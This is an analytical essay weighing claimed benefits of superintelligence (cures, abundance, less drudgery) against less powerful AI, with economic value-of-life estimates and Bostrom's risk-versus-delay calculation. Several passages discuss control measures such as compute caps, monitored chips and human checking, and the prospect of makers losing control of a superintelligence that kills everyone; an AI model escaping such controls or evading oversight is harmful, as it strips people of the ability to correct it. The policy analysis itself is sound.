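The economist Valerie Ramey later estimated, in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), that women of working age, including those with jobs, did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men did thirteen hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over the whole population, time spent on housework hardly changed. Much of the fall for women came as they took paid jobs, so it is hard to say how much of it the machines caused rather than merely allowed.

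The machines did relieve drudgery in another sense, because an hour of loading a washing machine is far better than an hour of scrubbing and wringing. The higher standards also had value, especially where cleanliness kept children healthy. But a family could not easily stay at the old standard and keep the time saved, since neighbours and teachers noticed a dirty collar. AI could have the same effect on office work, where a manager may soon expect twenty charts in every report if AI makes that possible.

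### The shorter working week

The history of paid work is more encouraging. The working week in rich countries has shortened by more than a third since the late nineteenth century, and the typical American now spends a third of her waking hours on leisure and sport, according to The Economist. Machines made this possible by letting people produce much more in an hour. This history is the best evidence that technology can free people from work on a large scale.

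Better machines did not shorten the working week on their own. For decades, unions went on strike for an eight-hour day, and in the United States a 1938 law made forty hours the standard week by 1940. Americans now produce more than four times as much per hour as in 1950, and the standard week is still forty hours. Germans, with much the same technology, work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. Part-time work explains part of that gap, and longer holidays and different agreements between workers and employers explain much of the rest.

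Some of the decline in work has not been relief from drudgery. Lindsey points out that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one fell from 97% in 1960 to 89% in the early 2020s, mostly among less skilled men with poor prospects. These men have more free time, but few would describe it as freedom from drudgery.

### Jobs or income

Most Americans say they would still prefer a job if AI replaced their wages with some other income. TIME reported that in a survey by two non-profits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, 52% would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% in one with guaranteed income. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti finds little enthusiasm for a future where AI does most of the work and people pursue their interests. Even among young people, fewer than 30% thought this would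 be good.

*Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which people overwhelmingly preferred creating good jobs to paying direct income support. Teslo thinks this is because work gives people agency, status and a sense of control over their lives. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses Blue Rose's AI research as messaging for the Democratic Party, since one of its aims was to find out which arguments win the party votes. That is a good reason to look for other polls, and the survey TIME reported had a similar result, though by a smaller margin.

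People's answers also depend on which alternatives a poll offers. The Western Journal describes a Heartland and Rasmussen poll in which 62% of voters supported taxing technology companies to pay every American a basic income. The question did not offer a guaranteed job as an alternative, so people who most wanted a job could still have supported the basic income.

None of this shows that people like the work itself. They may see a job as a safer source of money than a payment the next government could cancel. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted in TIME, thinks people are more confident that they can get ahead through work than that an AI economy will provide a good, stable income. To find out how much of people's work is drudgery, a pollster would have to promise them the same income for life and then ask which parts of their jobs they would keep.

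*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment, which Altman helped to fund, on what people do when some of the money arrives. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They spent most of the extra time on leisure.

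So people used some of the money to take a little more free time. They could hardly have taken much more, because $12,000 a year is not enough to live on and they knew the payments would stop. Economists have found that Swedish lottery winners, who can keep their money for good, also cut back on work only modestly, earning roughly $1,000 a year less for every $100,000 they win.

Vivalt and colleagues also looked at whether the money helped people move to better jobs, since someone with savings can afford to turn down a bad one. The people in the trial worked slightly less, but their working conditions did not improve. The researchers asked about conditions in detail, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small improvement.

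## Checking whether less powerful AI would be enough

Anyone who says we need superintelligence to cure disease, end scarcity or relieve drudgery assumes that nothing less would do so about as soon. This is the necessity claim. People who raise the substitution objection reject it. If less powerful AI can deliver most of the benefits, those benefits are a reason to build less powerful AI instead.

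The objection matters even if less powerful AI could provide only some of the benefits. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 100 million early deaths, and less powerful AI would prevent 80 million of them about as soon. Building superintelligence would then prevent only 20 million more, and an advocate has to weigh those 20 million against the extra risk of building it. They might still justify the risk, but they are a fifth of the benefit the argument seemed to offer.

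### Proposals for stopping short

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued for building less powerful AI instead of superintelligence in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks AI becomes most dangerous when one system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants companies to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at one task but lacks autonomy and generality, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would cap the computing used to train a model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and the computing used to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

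Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the same institute, applied similar reasoning to cancer on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. Her examples of useful AI include systems that read mammograms, predict whether a compound will be toxic, and help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Scientists built each of these tools from carefully prepared data about one problem. Javorsky argues that people who promise a cure from superintelligence are using the record of such tools to support something quite different.

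She also compares the $540 billion or more going into superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute, a ratio of 75 to 1. But most of the larger sum comes from companies that expect a profit, and they probably wouldn't give it to cancer researchers if they stopped building data centres.

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement is a few lines long and doesn't say how a ban would be enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft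 treaty, led by the United States and China, that shows what a ban might involve.

Suleyman proposes a "humanist superintelligence" that would have superhuman skill, mostly within particular fields, and real limits on its autonomy. He hopes it would bring "almost all the benefits of AI". Despite the name, this is a proposal for less powerful AI, because a system that far exceeded doctors at medicine but was ordinary at everything else would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

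| Proposal | What it would permit | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tool AI | Systems that lack high autonomy, generality or intelligence | Training or running any model above the computing caps |
| The 2025 Statement | Any AI short of superintelligence | Developing superintelligence until both conditions hold |
| The treaty by Scher and colleagues | Use of existing AI, and training runs up to 10²⁴ operations, with approval needed above 10²² | Larger training runs, and research that advances towards superintelligence |
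| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Superhuman skill in chosen fields, under human control | Nothing by law, but Microsoft says it will not build an unbounded, highly autonomous system |

The treaty is far stricter than the Statement requires. Its limit on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty allows. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and they accept that the world would lose some beneficial AI.

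Some of that loss would fall on the specialised tools that supporters of substitution want. AlphaFold is small enough to be allowed under the treaty, but ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would need an exception for models like it. A computing limit is easier to check than a limit on generality, but it doesn't distinguish between a large protein model and a small chatbot that took the same amount of computing to train.

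### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Suleyman's main example of his approach is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system his company described in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The study is good evidence of what AI can already do for patients.

Most earlier tests gave an AI all the facts of a case at once and asked it to choose an answer. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers made the test more realistic.

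"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" tests doctors and AI on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file plays the patient and the laboratory. It reveals a finding only when asked for it, and makes up a plausible result for any test that the real doctors never ran. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The researchers also add up what the visits and tests would cost.

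MAI-DxO gets one language model to play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes.

The *Science* study reports these results, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
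|---|---|---|
| 304 hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone. In a real hospital, specialists or a team would usually take on cases as hard as the journal's, so the study doesn't show that AI beats the best care available. It suggests that AI could help patients whose only doctor is a generalist, as is the case in much of the world. But in the cheapest widely reported setting of Nori and colleagues' system, the AI ordered about $2,400 of visits and tests per case at American prices. The poorest countries spend less than $100 per person a year on all health care, and any scans an AI orders can be done only where there is a scanner.

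Other studies have had similar results, with similar limits. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model beat physicians at diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, cautioned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that o1 was giving second opinions and wasn't managing patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 general models that found the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing the possibilities beforehand, which doctors need early on to decide what to rule out. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital, where patients will receive normal care while researchers compare its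 advice with the doctors'.

We can learn very little from the study about finding cures, because doctors had already found and published the answer to every case. A researcher looking for a cure for Alzheimer's has no such case file to consult and has to wait years for experimental results, whereas the simulated laboratory returned test results at once. A correct diagnosis also helps only if a treatment exists. An AI that recognised every case of pancreatic cancer would save some patients by catching it earlier, but would leave most of the others with the same few drugs.

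### General models keep catching up

Defenders of superintelligence can reply that specialised AI is a poor substitute because general models keep overtaking it. Microsoft's results support this. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5, a general model, scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Adding the panel of doctors raised the score by about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by roughly $3,000, from $8,400. So the general model accounted for about nine-tenths of the lead over the physicians.

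The panel helps more in some conditions than in others. On the hard cases, it raised the score of the newer GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, and that of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46% to almost 69%. On emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

General models have done better than specialized ones before. In 2023, Nori and other Microsoft researchers showed that GPT-4, with careful prompting, could beat Google's specially trained Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions. In 2024, Google DeepMind used systems built for mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later a version of its general Gemini model reached gold.

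General models tend to outperform specialised ones when people have written down most of what a task requires. They have not replaced AlphaFold, which learned from measured protein structures, and a general model can run AlphaFold when a task requires a structure. Microsoft is also pursuing specialisation by developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*.

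This reply weakens the proposals that depend on narrow systems, but it gives much less support to the claim that superintelligence is necessary. GPT-5 is general, but nobody thinks it is a superintelligence. If it can diagnose most of these cases, less powerful AI is enough for diagnosis.

### Whether general ability can be left out

A more serious reply is that the hardest problems may require abilities that nobody can separate from general ability. An AI running a cancer research programme would have to read thousands of papers, choose experiments, write software, deal with suppliers, notice laboratory mistakes and answer regulators' questions. If its makers removed one of these skills, people would have to do that part of the job, but an AI with all of them could also run a company or help someone design a weapon.

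Suleyman calls MAI-DxO a "great directional example" of humanist superintelligence, and says such focused systems are easier to contain. But only its instructions limit it to medicine. The underlying model can also write malware or poetry, so anyone with direct access to it can get around that limit. Microsoft's healthcare model would be a better test if the company trained it mainly on medicine and it turned out to be excellent at diagnosis and poor at most other things.

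Limiting autonomy may work better than limiting generality. In the ten-year project, thinking takes four years. If an AI did that thinking instantly and people spent five months checking its decisions, the project would take about 6.4 years, compared with six without the checking. Keeping people in charge would slow that project only slightly. It would be much harder if the AI could run a thousand projects at once, because they would need a thousand times as much checking and companies would be under pressure to check less.

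An AI able to run the whole programme might also already count as a superintelligence. A single copy might only match a very good scientist, but the millions of copies that Amodei imagines could share what they learn, and together they might far outperform any human institution. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes the scientific community, but the copies would be much better integrated than that community is.

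This is a problem for anyone who supports the 2025 Statement and expects AI to cure most diseases. The Statement forbids those copies if together they count as a superintelligence. If they don't, it permits them, but they could be nearly as dangerous, since an AI that can run a biology programme could probably also run an AI research programme. That is why Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate research on itself. Their plan might mean doing without the virtual biologist Amodei describes.

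So I would not accept Suleyman's "almost all the benefits" without better evidence. But the reply doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary either. It gives a reason to think some cures need AI that is general and fairly autonomous, and AGI would be both. An advocate of superintelligence still has to explain why the AI must also be far better than the best human scientists.

### Whether a limit would last

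Even a sensible limit may fail if competitors ignore it. A company that restricts its AI to medicine may lose customers to one that sells a system for everything, and a country that restricts its companies may fall behind one that doesn't. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may "develop faster and operate more freely". Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

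Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that covers every country. AI chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a leading model needs thousands of them, so inspectors could track them. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on computing would permit more capable models every year. The proposed treaty therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

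This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary limits, but it does little to defend the argument from need. A company that builds superintelligence for fear of its rivals is no longer building it to meet patients' needs, and it would have the same reason to build it even if less powerful AI could cure every disease.

### Working through one disease

A reader can check the substitution objection for any particular benefit by making three lists.

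1. What today's AI and existing methods could deliver if everyone who needed them had them.
2. What a better but specialised system could add.
3. What remains.

The case for superintelligence can include part of the third list, and anything on the first two that superintelligence would deliver much sooner. Breast cancer, which killed about 670,000 people in 2022, is a useful example because doctors already know a lot about treating it.

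Existing medicine could prevent many more deaths. According to the World Health Organization, about one woman in 12 in the most developed countries is diagnosed with breast cancer during her life, and one in 71 dies of it. In the least developed countries, one in 27 is diagnosed and one in 48 dies. These figures suggest that the disease kills about 17% of women diagnosed in the first group and 56% in the second. Part of the gap exists because screening in rich countries finds some tumours that would never have killed anyone. Much of the rest comes from late diagnosis and lack of treatment, which countries could fix with existing surgery, drugs and radiotherapy.

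AI can help with early detection. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) points out that nearly all American patients survive five years if doctors find the cancer before it spreads, but only about a third do if it has reached distant parts of the body. These figures exaggerate the value of finding cancer early. If a woman will die at 70 whatever her doctors do, finding her tumour at 64 instead of 67 makes her a five-year survivor without lengthening her life. Screening does save lives, but fewer than the comparison implies.

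The best trial of AI in screening, which Demsas also cites, covered more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Among those whose mammograms were read with AI, 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings. That difference could have been due to chance, but the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which could matter a lot in countries with few radiologists. It would not help women who never get screened. In 2021 about a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or bowel cancer, and many of them needed a reminder, an appointment or insurance more than better software.

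The second list includes drugs for proteins that chemists have struggled to target. Demsas puts these at about 85% of all proteins, including p53 and c-Myc, which play a part in many cancers. A specialised system that designs molecules might find drugs that act on some of them. Another might predict which small tumours will never spread, so that more women could safely avoid chemotherapy. Any new drug would still need human trials.

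Most of what remains is cancer that has already spread, or that comes back. Tumours evolve, so a drug that works for a year may stop working, and some breast cancers return twenty years after treatment. An AI that could run its own research might make progress here. But researchers testing a drug to prevent late relapses would have to follow patients for a decade or more, and no AI could shorten that wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who debated Demsas, also doubts that language models will do as well at cancer as at tasks with checkable answers.

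The substitution objection is strong for breast cancer, because a large share of the avoidable deaths belong on the first list and the case for superintelligence would have to rest mainly on the third. Most patients with motor neurone disease, by contrast, die within a few years of their first symptoms, and riluzole, the standard drug, typically adds only a few months. Wider access to today's medicine would save almost none of them, and nobody knows whether a specialised system would be enough. The case for needing superintelligence is much stronger for diseases like this one, though they kill far fewer people than the diseases we already know how to treat.

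## Comparing the three benefits with each other

A cancer patient, a family living on $3 a day and a clerk who hates her job lack different things, so comparing the three benefits requires a common unit. Years of life suit this comparison better than money, which economists usually use, because a sum that would transform the family's life would hardly matter to the clerk.

### What a year of life is worth

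Economists work out the value of a life from the risks people accept. Suppose a dangerous job carries an extra one in 10,000 chance of death each year, and workers want $1,000 more a year to take it. Ten thousand of these workers would receive an extra $10 million a year in total, and on average one of them would die from the added risk, so economists say the workers value a life at $10 million.

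Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, about 40 years, at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is 6.25 times the roughly $40,000 the average American consumes in a year, and Jones rounds this ratio to six. A year of life can be worth more than a person spends in it because the first few thousand dollars pay for food and housing, while the last few thousand might buy a better sofa. Economists measure the year's value in those last, least useful dollars, so it takes many of them to match it.

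A logarithm is a common way to model the falling value of extra consumption. It makes every doubling equally valuable, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year helps as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. With Jones's figure, a year lived at consumption c has the value

value of a year = 6 + ln(c / $40,000)

An average American year scores 6, and a year with twice the consumption scores 6.69.

### Why richer societies spend more on survival

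The same reasoning may explain why countries devote more of their income to health as they get richer. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) treats lifetime welfare as years lived multiplied by the value of each year. Each increase in consumption adds less to the value of a year than the one before, but another year of life adds a whole year's value however many came before it. So people who already consume a lot gain more by spending on survival. American health spending rose from 5.2% of total spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and Hall and Jones calculate that the best share would probably exceed 30% by 2050.

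Hall and Jones's explanation works only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than a logarithm implies. Economists measure how fast it falls by its curvature, which is 1 for a logarithm. They use 2, based on studies of how people save, invest and work. With curvature close to 1, the best share of spending on health in their model would have fallen, because medicine also becomes harder to improve.

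The rise in health spending is therefore some evidence for a curvature of 2, but only if Americans were choosing sensibly, and most of them don't see the price of treatment because of insurance. Health spending has also stayed at around 17 or 18% of GDP since about 2010, apart from a jump during the pandemic, even though Americans have become richer.

With a curvature of 2, the formula becomes

value of a year = 7 − $40,000 / c

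An average year still scores 6, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. As Jones points out, even infinite consumption would then add surprisingly little to a person's welfare.

### A worked example

Take an average American, and assume that:

- she has 40 years left and consumes $40,000 a year
- a year of her life is worth six times a year's consumption, and the logarithmic formula holds
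- later years count as much as earlier ones
- any extra years would be as good as her present ones.

Doubling her consumption for life would add 0.69 a year for 40 years, or 27.7 in total. An extra year of her present life is worth 6, so the doubling is worth about 4.6 extra years (27.7 / 6).

She is awake for 112 hours a week. If ten of those hours are drudgery worth nothing to her, and she could spend them on something as good as her average waking hour, she would gain 10/112 of 40 years, or about 3.6 years. This is close to an upper limit, since few people would prefer being unconscious to doing chores. If we instead estimate the gain from what she would pay, and she would pay $20 an hour to be rid of those ten hours, or $10,400 a year, the formula makes the relief worth about two years.

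Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, calculated how much longer Germans would live if nobody died of cancer. A newborn would gain 3.25 years. The average German, who has about 39 years left, would gain 2.66. Gandjour cites similar results for other countries, including two to three years for American newborns and about four for Dutch boys.

*Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* estimates that eliminating deaths from cardiovascular disease, including heart disease and stroke, would add 8.13 years to life expectancy in China, compared with 2.68 years for cancer and 0.24 for diabetes.

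| Change | Worth in extra years, logarithmic formula | Worth in extra years, curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ten times the consumption | 15.4 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited consumption | No limit | 6.7 |
| Ten fewer hours of drudgery a week | Up to 3.6 | Up to 3.6 |
| No deaths from cancer | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| No deaths from cardiovascular disease | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Living to 150 instead of 80 | 70 | 70 |

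The figures for consumption depend heavily on the value of a year of life. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses $580,000, a figure taken from the American government's assessments of regulations. At that value, which is 14.5 times average consumption, doubling average consumption would be worth 1.9 years of life. If a year of life were worth three times average consumption, the doubling would be worth 9.2 years.

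The order of the smaller benefits is uncertain. Curing cancer looks less valuable to this woman than doubling her income, but a different estimate of what people will pay for safety could reverse that. Living to 150 ranks first under all of these assumptions, setting aside unlimited consumption, which nobody could have.

### Why ageing matters more than any one disease

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If a cure removed a fifth of the risk at every age, aging would bring a person's risk back to its previous level in about 2.6 years, which is close to Gandjour's estimate. Someone saved from cancer at 75 still faces the other risks of old age, and will probably die of something else within a decade or so.

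Curing more diseases follows the same pattern. Halving the risk of death at every age would add about eight years of life, and removing nine-tenths of it would add about 27. A treatment that stopped the risk from doubling would add far more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts life expectancy without ageing at about 1,400 years. The table uses the 150-year lifespan Amodei expects, which is enough to determine the ranking.

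Slower ageing would also make the extra years better. A cancer cure would add years mostly in old age, when many people are ill. Health economists account for this using the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how good it is. Hall and Jones cite weights of 0.73 at age 65 and 0.62 at 85, compared with 1 for a newborn. These weights would reduce the 2.7 years gained from curing cancer to about 1.8, though the cure would also spare people the illness, which partly offsets this reduction. Their model implies that a 65-year-old would give up 82% of her consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old.

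*All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) finds that making Americans' lives healthier is worth more than making them longer, but that better health brings diminishing gains unless people also live longer. Slower ageing improves health and lengthens life. They estimate that a slowdown that adds one year to life expectancy is worth $38 trillion and one that adds ten years is worth $367 trillion, so the tenth year is worth nearly as much as the first.

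These sums are not comparable with the $197 trillion that Philipson and colleagues give for eliminating American cancer deaths over 35 years, because the totals cover different periods and use different values for a year of life. Comparing them directly would make curing cancer appear to be worth as much as five extra years of life from slower ageing, although it adds only two or three.

Slowing ageing has the largest estimated benefit in the table but the weakest evidence that it can be achieved. Nobody has shown that any drug slows human ageing, while economies have doubled many times. But the estimated benefit is so large that even a one in fifteen chance of 70 extra years has about the same expected value as a certain doubling of consumption.

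### The ranking for someone in extreme poverty

Someone who lives on $3 a day consumes about $1,100 a year. The logarithmic formula gives a year of that life a value of 2.4, or about $2,600 in money. This dollar figure is a hundredth of the American one because it reflects how little the person has to spend, and it does not measure how much she wants to live.

If she also has 40 years left, doubling her consumption is worth about 11.5 extra years to her. Raising it to the American average is worth about 60 extra years, nearly as much as living to 150.

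Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death*, estimate that preventing all cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69 would add 1.44 years to life expectancy in the most developed countries but only 0.76 in the least developed, where more people die of other causes first. So for the people whose poverty makes the argument from scarcity persuasive, more income would do much more good than curing cancer, and it might even do as much good as slower ageing if growth were fast enough.

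A curvature of 2 cannot be used to check this result. It gives a negative value to any year lived on less than about $5,700, which implies that the person would be better off dead. Probably more than half of humanity lives on less than that, and poor people go to great lengths to stay alive. The formula may describe how Americans choose between consumer goods and medical care, but it fails for the poorest people.

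### How the benefits affect each other

Longer life and more goods each make the other more valuable, because lifetime welfare is the number of years times the value of each year. Doubling consumption is worth 4.6 years of life to someone with 40 years left, but 12.7 to someone with 110 left. Ten free hours a week also add up to much more over a longer life. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues similarly find that preventing one disease is worth more if the patient won't soon die of another. This is partly why they value slower ageing so highly.

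The benefits can also work against each other. A worker who retires at 65 and lives to 150 needs an income for 85 years. Unless goods become very cheap or someone else pays, she will have to keep working, perhaps at the job she hoped to leave.

Ending paid work creates a similar problem, because most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. Relief from drudgery therefore benefits them only if they keep their income. Suppose an AI takes over ten hours of a worker's drudgery a week and this halves her consumption. She gains at most 3.6 years from the free time. She loses 4.6 years from the lower consumption by the logarithmic formula, or 6.7 with a curvature of 2, so she ends up worse off.

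An expensive cure can also leave people with less to spend on other goods. New cancer drugs in Germany cost about €101,000 for each year of life they add. Gandjour calculates that eliminating cancer at that price would triple the country's health spending. Even if prices fell as patents expired, the share of income that Germans pay for health insurance would rise from 15.7% to 37%. By the logarithmic formula, losing that much income would take away about 1.9 of the 2.7 years that the cure added for the average person. Abundance would help by making the cure cheap, so people would keep nearly all of the gain.

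Finally, all three benefits need computing power and electricity. A chip being used to design proteins can't be used to answer customers' emails at the same time, and a data centre may use power that would otherwise have gone to homes. Companies will tend to sell computing to whoever pays most, so an advertising firm may outbid researchers working on a disease that mainly affects poor people. Better chips and more power stations would ease the competition. The competition may also affect medicine less than office work, because so much of the time in drug development is spent waiting for trials.

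### What people hope for and fear

In a survey published by Anthropic (2026), YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The survey ran in November and December 2025. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities with 36%. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23%.

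Making life easier was the leading hope closest to relief from drudgery, but people chose it only slightly more often than the roughly 18% expected if everyone had chosen at random. An end to scarcity was not among the top four hopes.

The most common fears were job loss, which worried 64%, and becoming unable to think without AI, which worried 56%. The survey doesn't show that more people fear for their jobs than hope for cures, because people could choose only three hopes but any number of the 20 fears, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Anthropic had earlier interviewed 81,000 Claude users around the world, and job loss and dependence on AI were among their main fears too. Those people had chosen to use the product, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

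Such answers show what people care about, but not how much of one benefit they would give up for another or how likely they think each one is. A more useful survey would have people choose between, say, a cure for cancer and twice their income. It would also need to include people outside the United States, since someone living on $3 a day might well put income first.

The answers expose a weakness in the table, which ranks curing cancer below doubling an American's income. Probably few of the people who chose disease were thinking of an average gain of 2.7 years. That average includes the roughly four in five Americans who die of something other than cancer and would gain nothing directly from a cure. Each person a cure saved would gain about twelve years on average. Many people have also watched a parent die of cancer, and an average gain in years doesn't measure the pain or the grief.

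### Whether one scale is enough

Longer life or more goods may not be able to make up for some losses. Teslo argues that people fear losing their agency and purpose, and that promising to cure disease treats them as if they had only material needs. She would not accept a cure that came with a permanent loss of standing for most people.

The scale can represent part of this objection by lowering the value of each year. If losing their purpose made people's lives half as good, someone with 40 years left would lose the equivalent of 20, far more than a cancer cure would add. But the scale also implies that 110 years at half quality are better than 40 at full quality, and Teslo would presumably refuse that exchange. The disagreement is about whether purpose can be traded for years at all, so more precise figures would not settle it.

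Suffering raises a similar problem. By the logarithmic formula, giving a million comfortable Americans an extra $40 each for one year is worth about 167 years of life, as much as preventing thirteen cancer deaths. Many people would find this repugnant.

An economist could reply that people make the same choice for themselves. Most would rather keep $40 than spend it on reducing their own risk of death by a few in a million. This is a good defence when the people who get the money also run the risk, but it is much weaker when the money goes to comfortable people and somebody else gets cancer.

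The formula gives some priority to the poor, because an extra $1,000 is worth about 26 times as much to someone on $1,100 a year as to someone on $40,000. It gives no further priority to people who are suffering, but anyone who thinks it should can add a weight. Giving double weight to the years gained from curing cancer, for example, would raise their value from 2.7 to 5.3 and put the cure ahead of doubling an American's income.

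Such a weight would also make ageing less dominant. Most of the 70 years in the table's last row would go to people who had already had a full life by today's standards. Dying at 80 is still a harm to someone who wants to go on living, but many people would think it less urgent than a child's death from malaria or a lifetime on $3 a day, even if they accepted every figure in the table.

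## Weighing the benefits against catastrophe and delay

The last of the five claims is that the benefits of superintelligence are worth the risk of building it. The worst risk is that its makers lose control of it and it kills everyone. More time for safety research might lower that risk, but people would keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is the source of the estimate of 1,400 years for life without ageing. In it, he also weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that would occur during a delay.

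### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who might die on the operating table but will die before long without an operation. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. Whether and when the patient should have the operation depends on how dangerous it is, how many good years it would give her, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

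About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. This is true, but those people would die at different times and their children would carry on, whereas extinction would kill everyone together.

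Bostrom sets this difference aside by taking a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by how it affects people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice.

### The simplest test

Suppose the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives the 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then lengthens the average life if

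(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The general condition allows for differences in the quality of life as well:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after it. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6%.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, a case Bostrom also considers, the limit falls to 33%. The table applies the same test to the benefits compared earlier, for someone with 40 years left.

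| What success brings | Worth in extra years | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | 2.7 | 6% |
| Ten fewer hours of drudgery a week | Up to 3.6 | 8% |
| Twice the consumption (logarithmic formula) | 4.6 | 10% |
| Longer life, with ageing only partly treated | 20 | 33% |
| Living to 150 instead of 80 | 70 | 64% |
| No ageing | 1,360 | 97% |

The benefits that advocates mention most often would justify at most a 10% risk of catastrophe, even if less powerful AI could provide none of them. Only a great extension of life would justify a higher risk.

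### If success does not bring long life

Nobody knows whether even a well-behaved superintelligence could stop ageing. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that it could, and that otherwise people live as long as they do now. The average life after a successful launch is then 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years. A launch with a 25% risk of killing everyone would still pass the test.

Many people would reject that gamble, since in 99 cases out of 100 humanity would have run the risk for nothing. The calculation gives the same result if the treatment is certain to work but only one person in a hundred can get it. The other 99 would then run a 25% risk of death for someone else's benefit.

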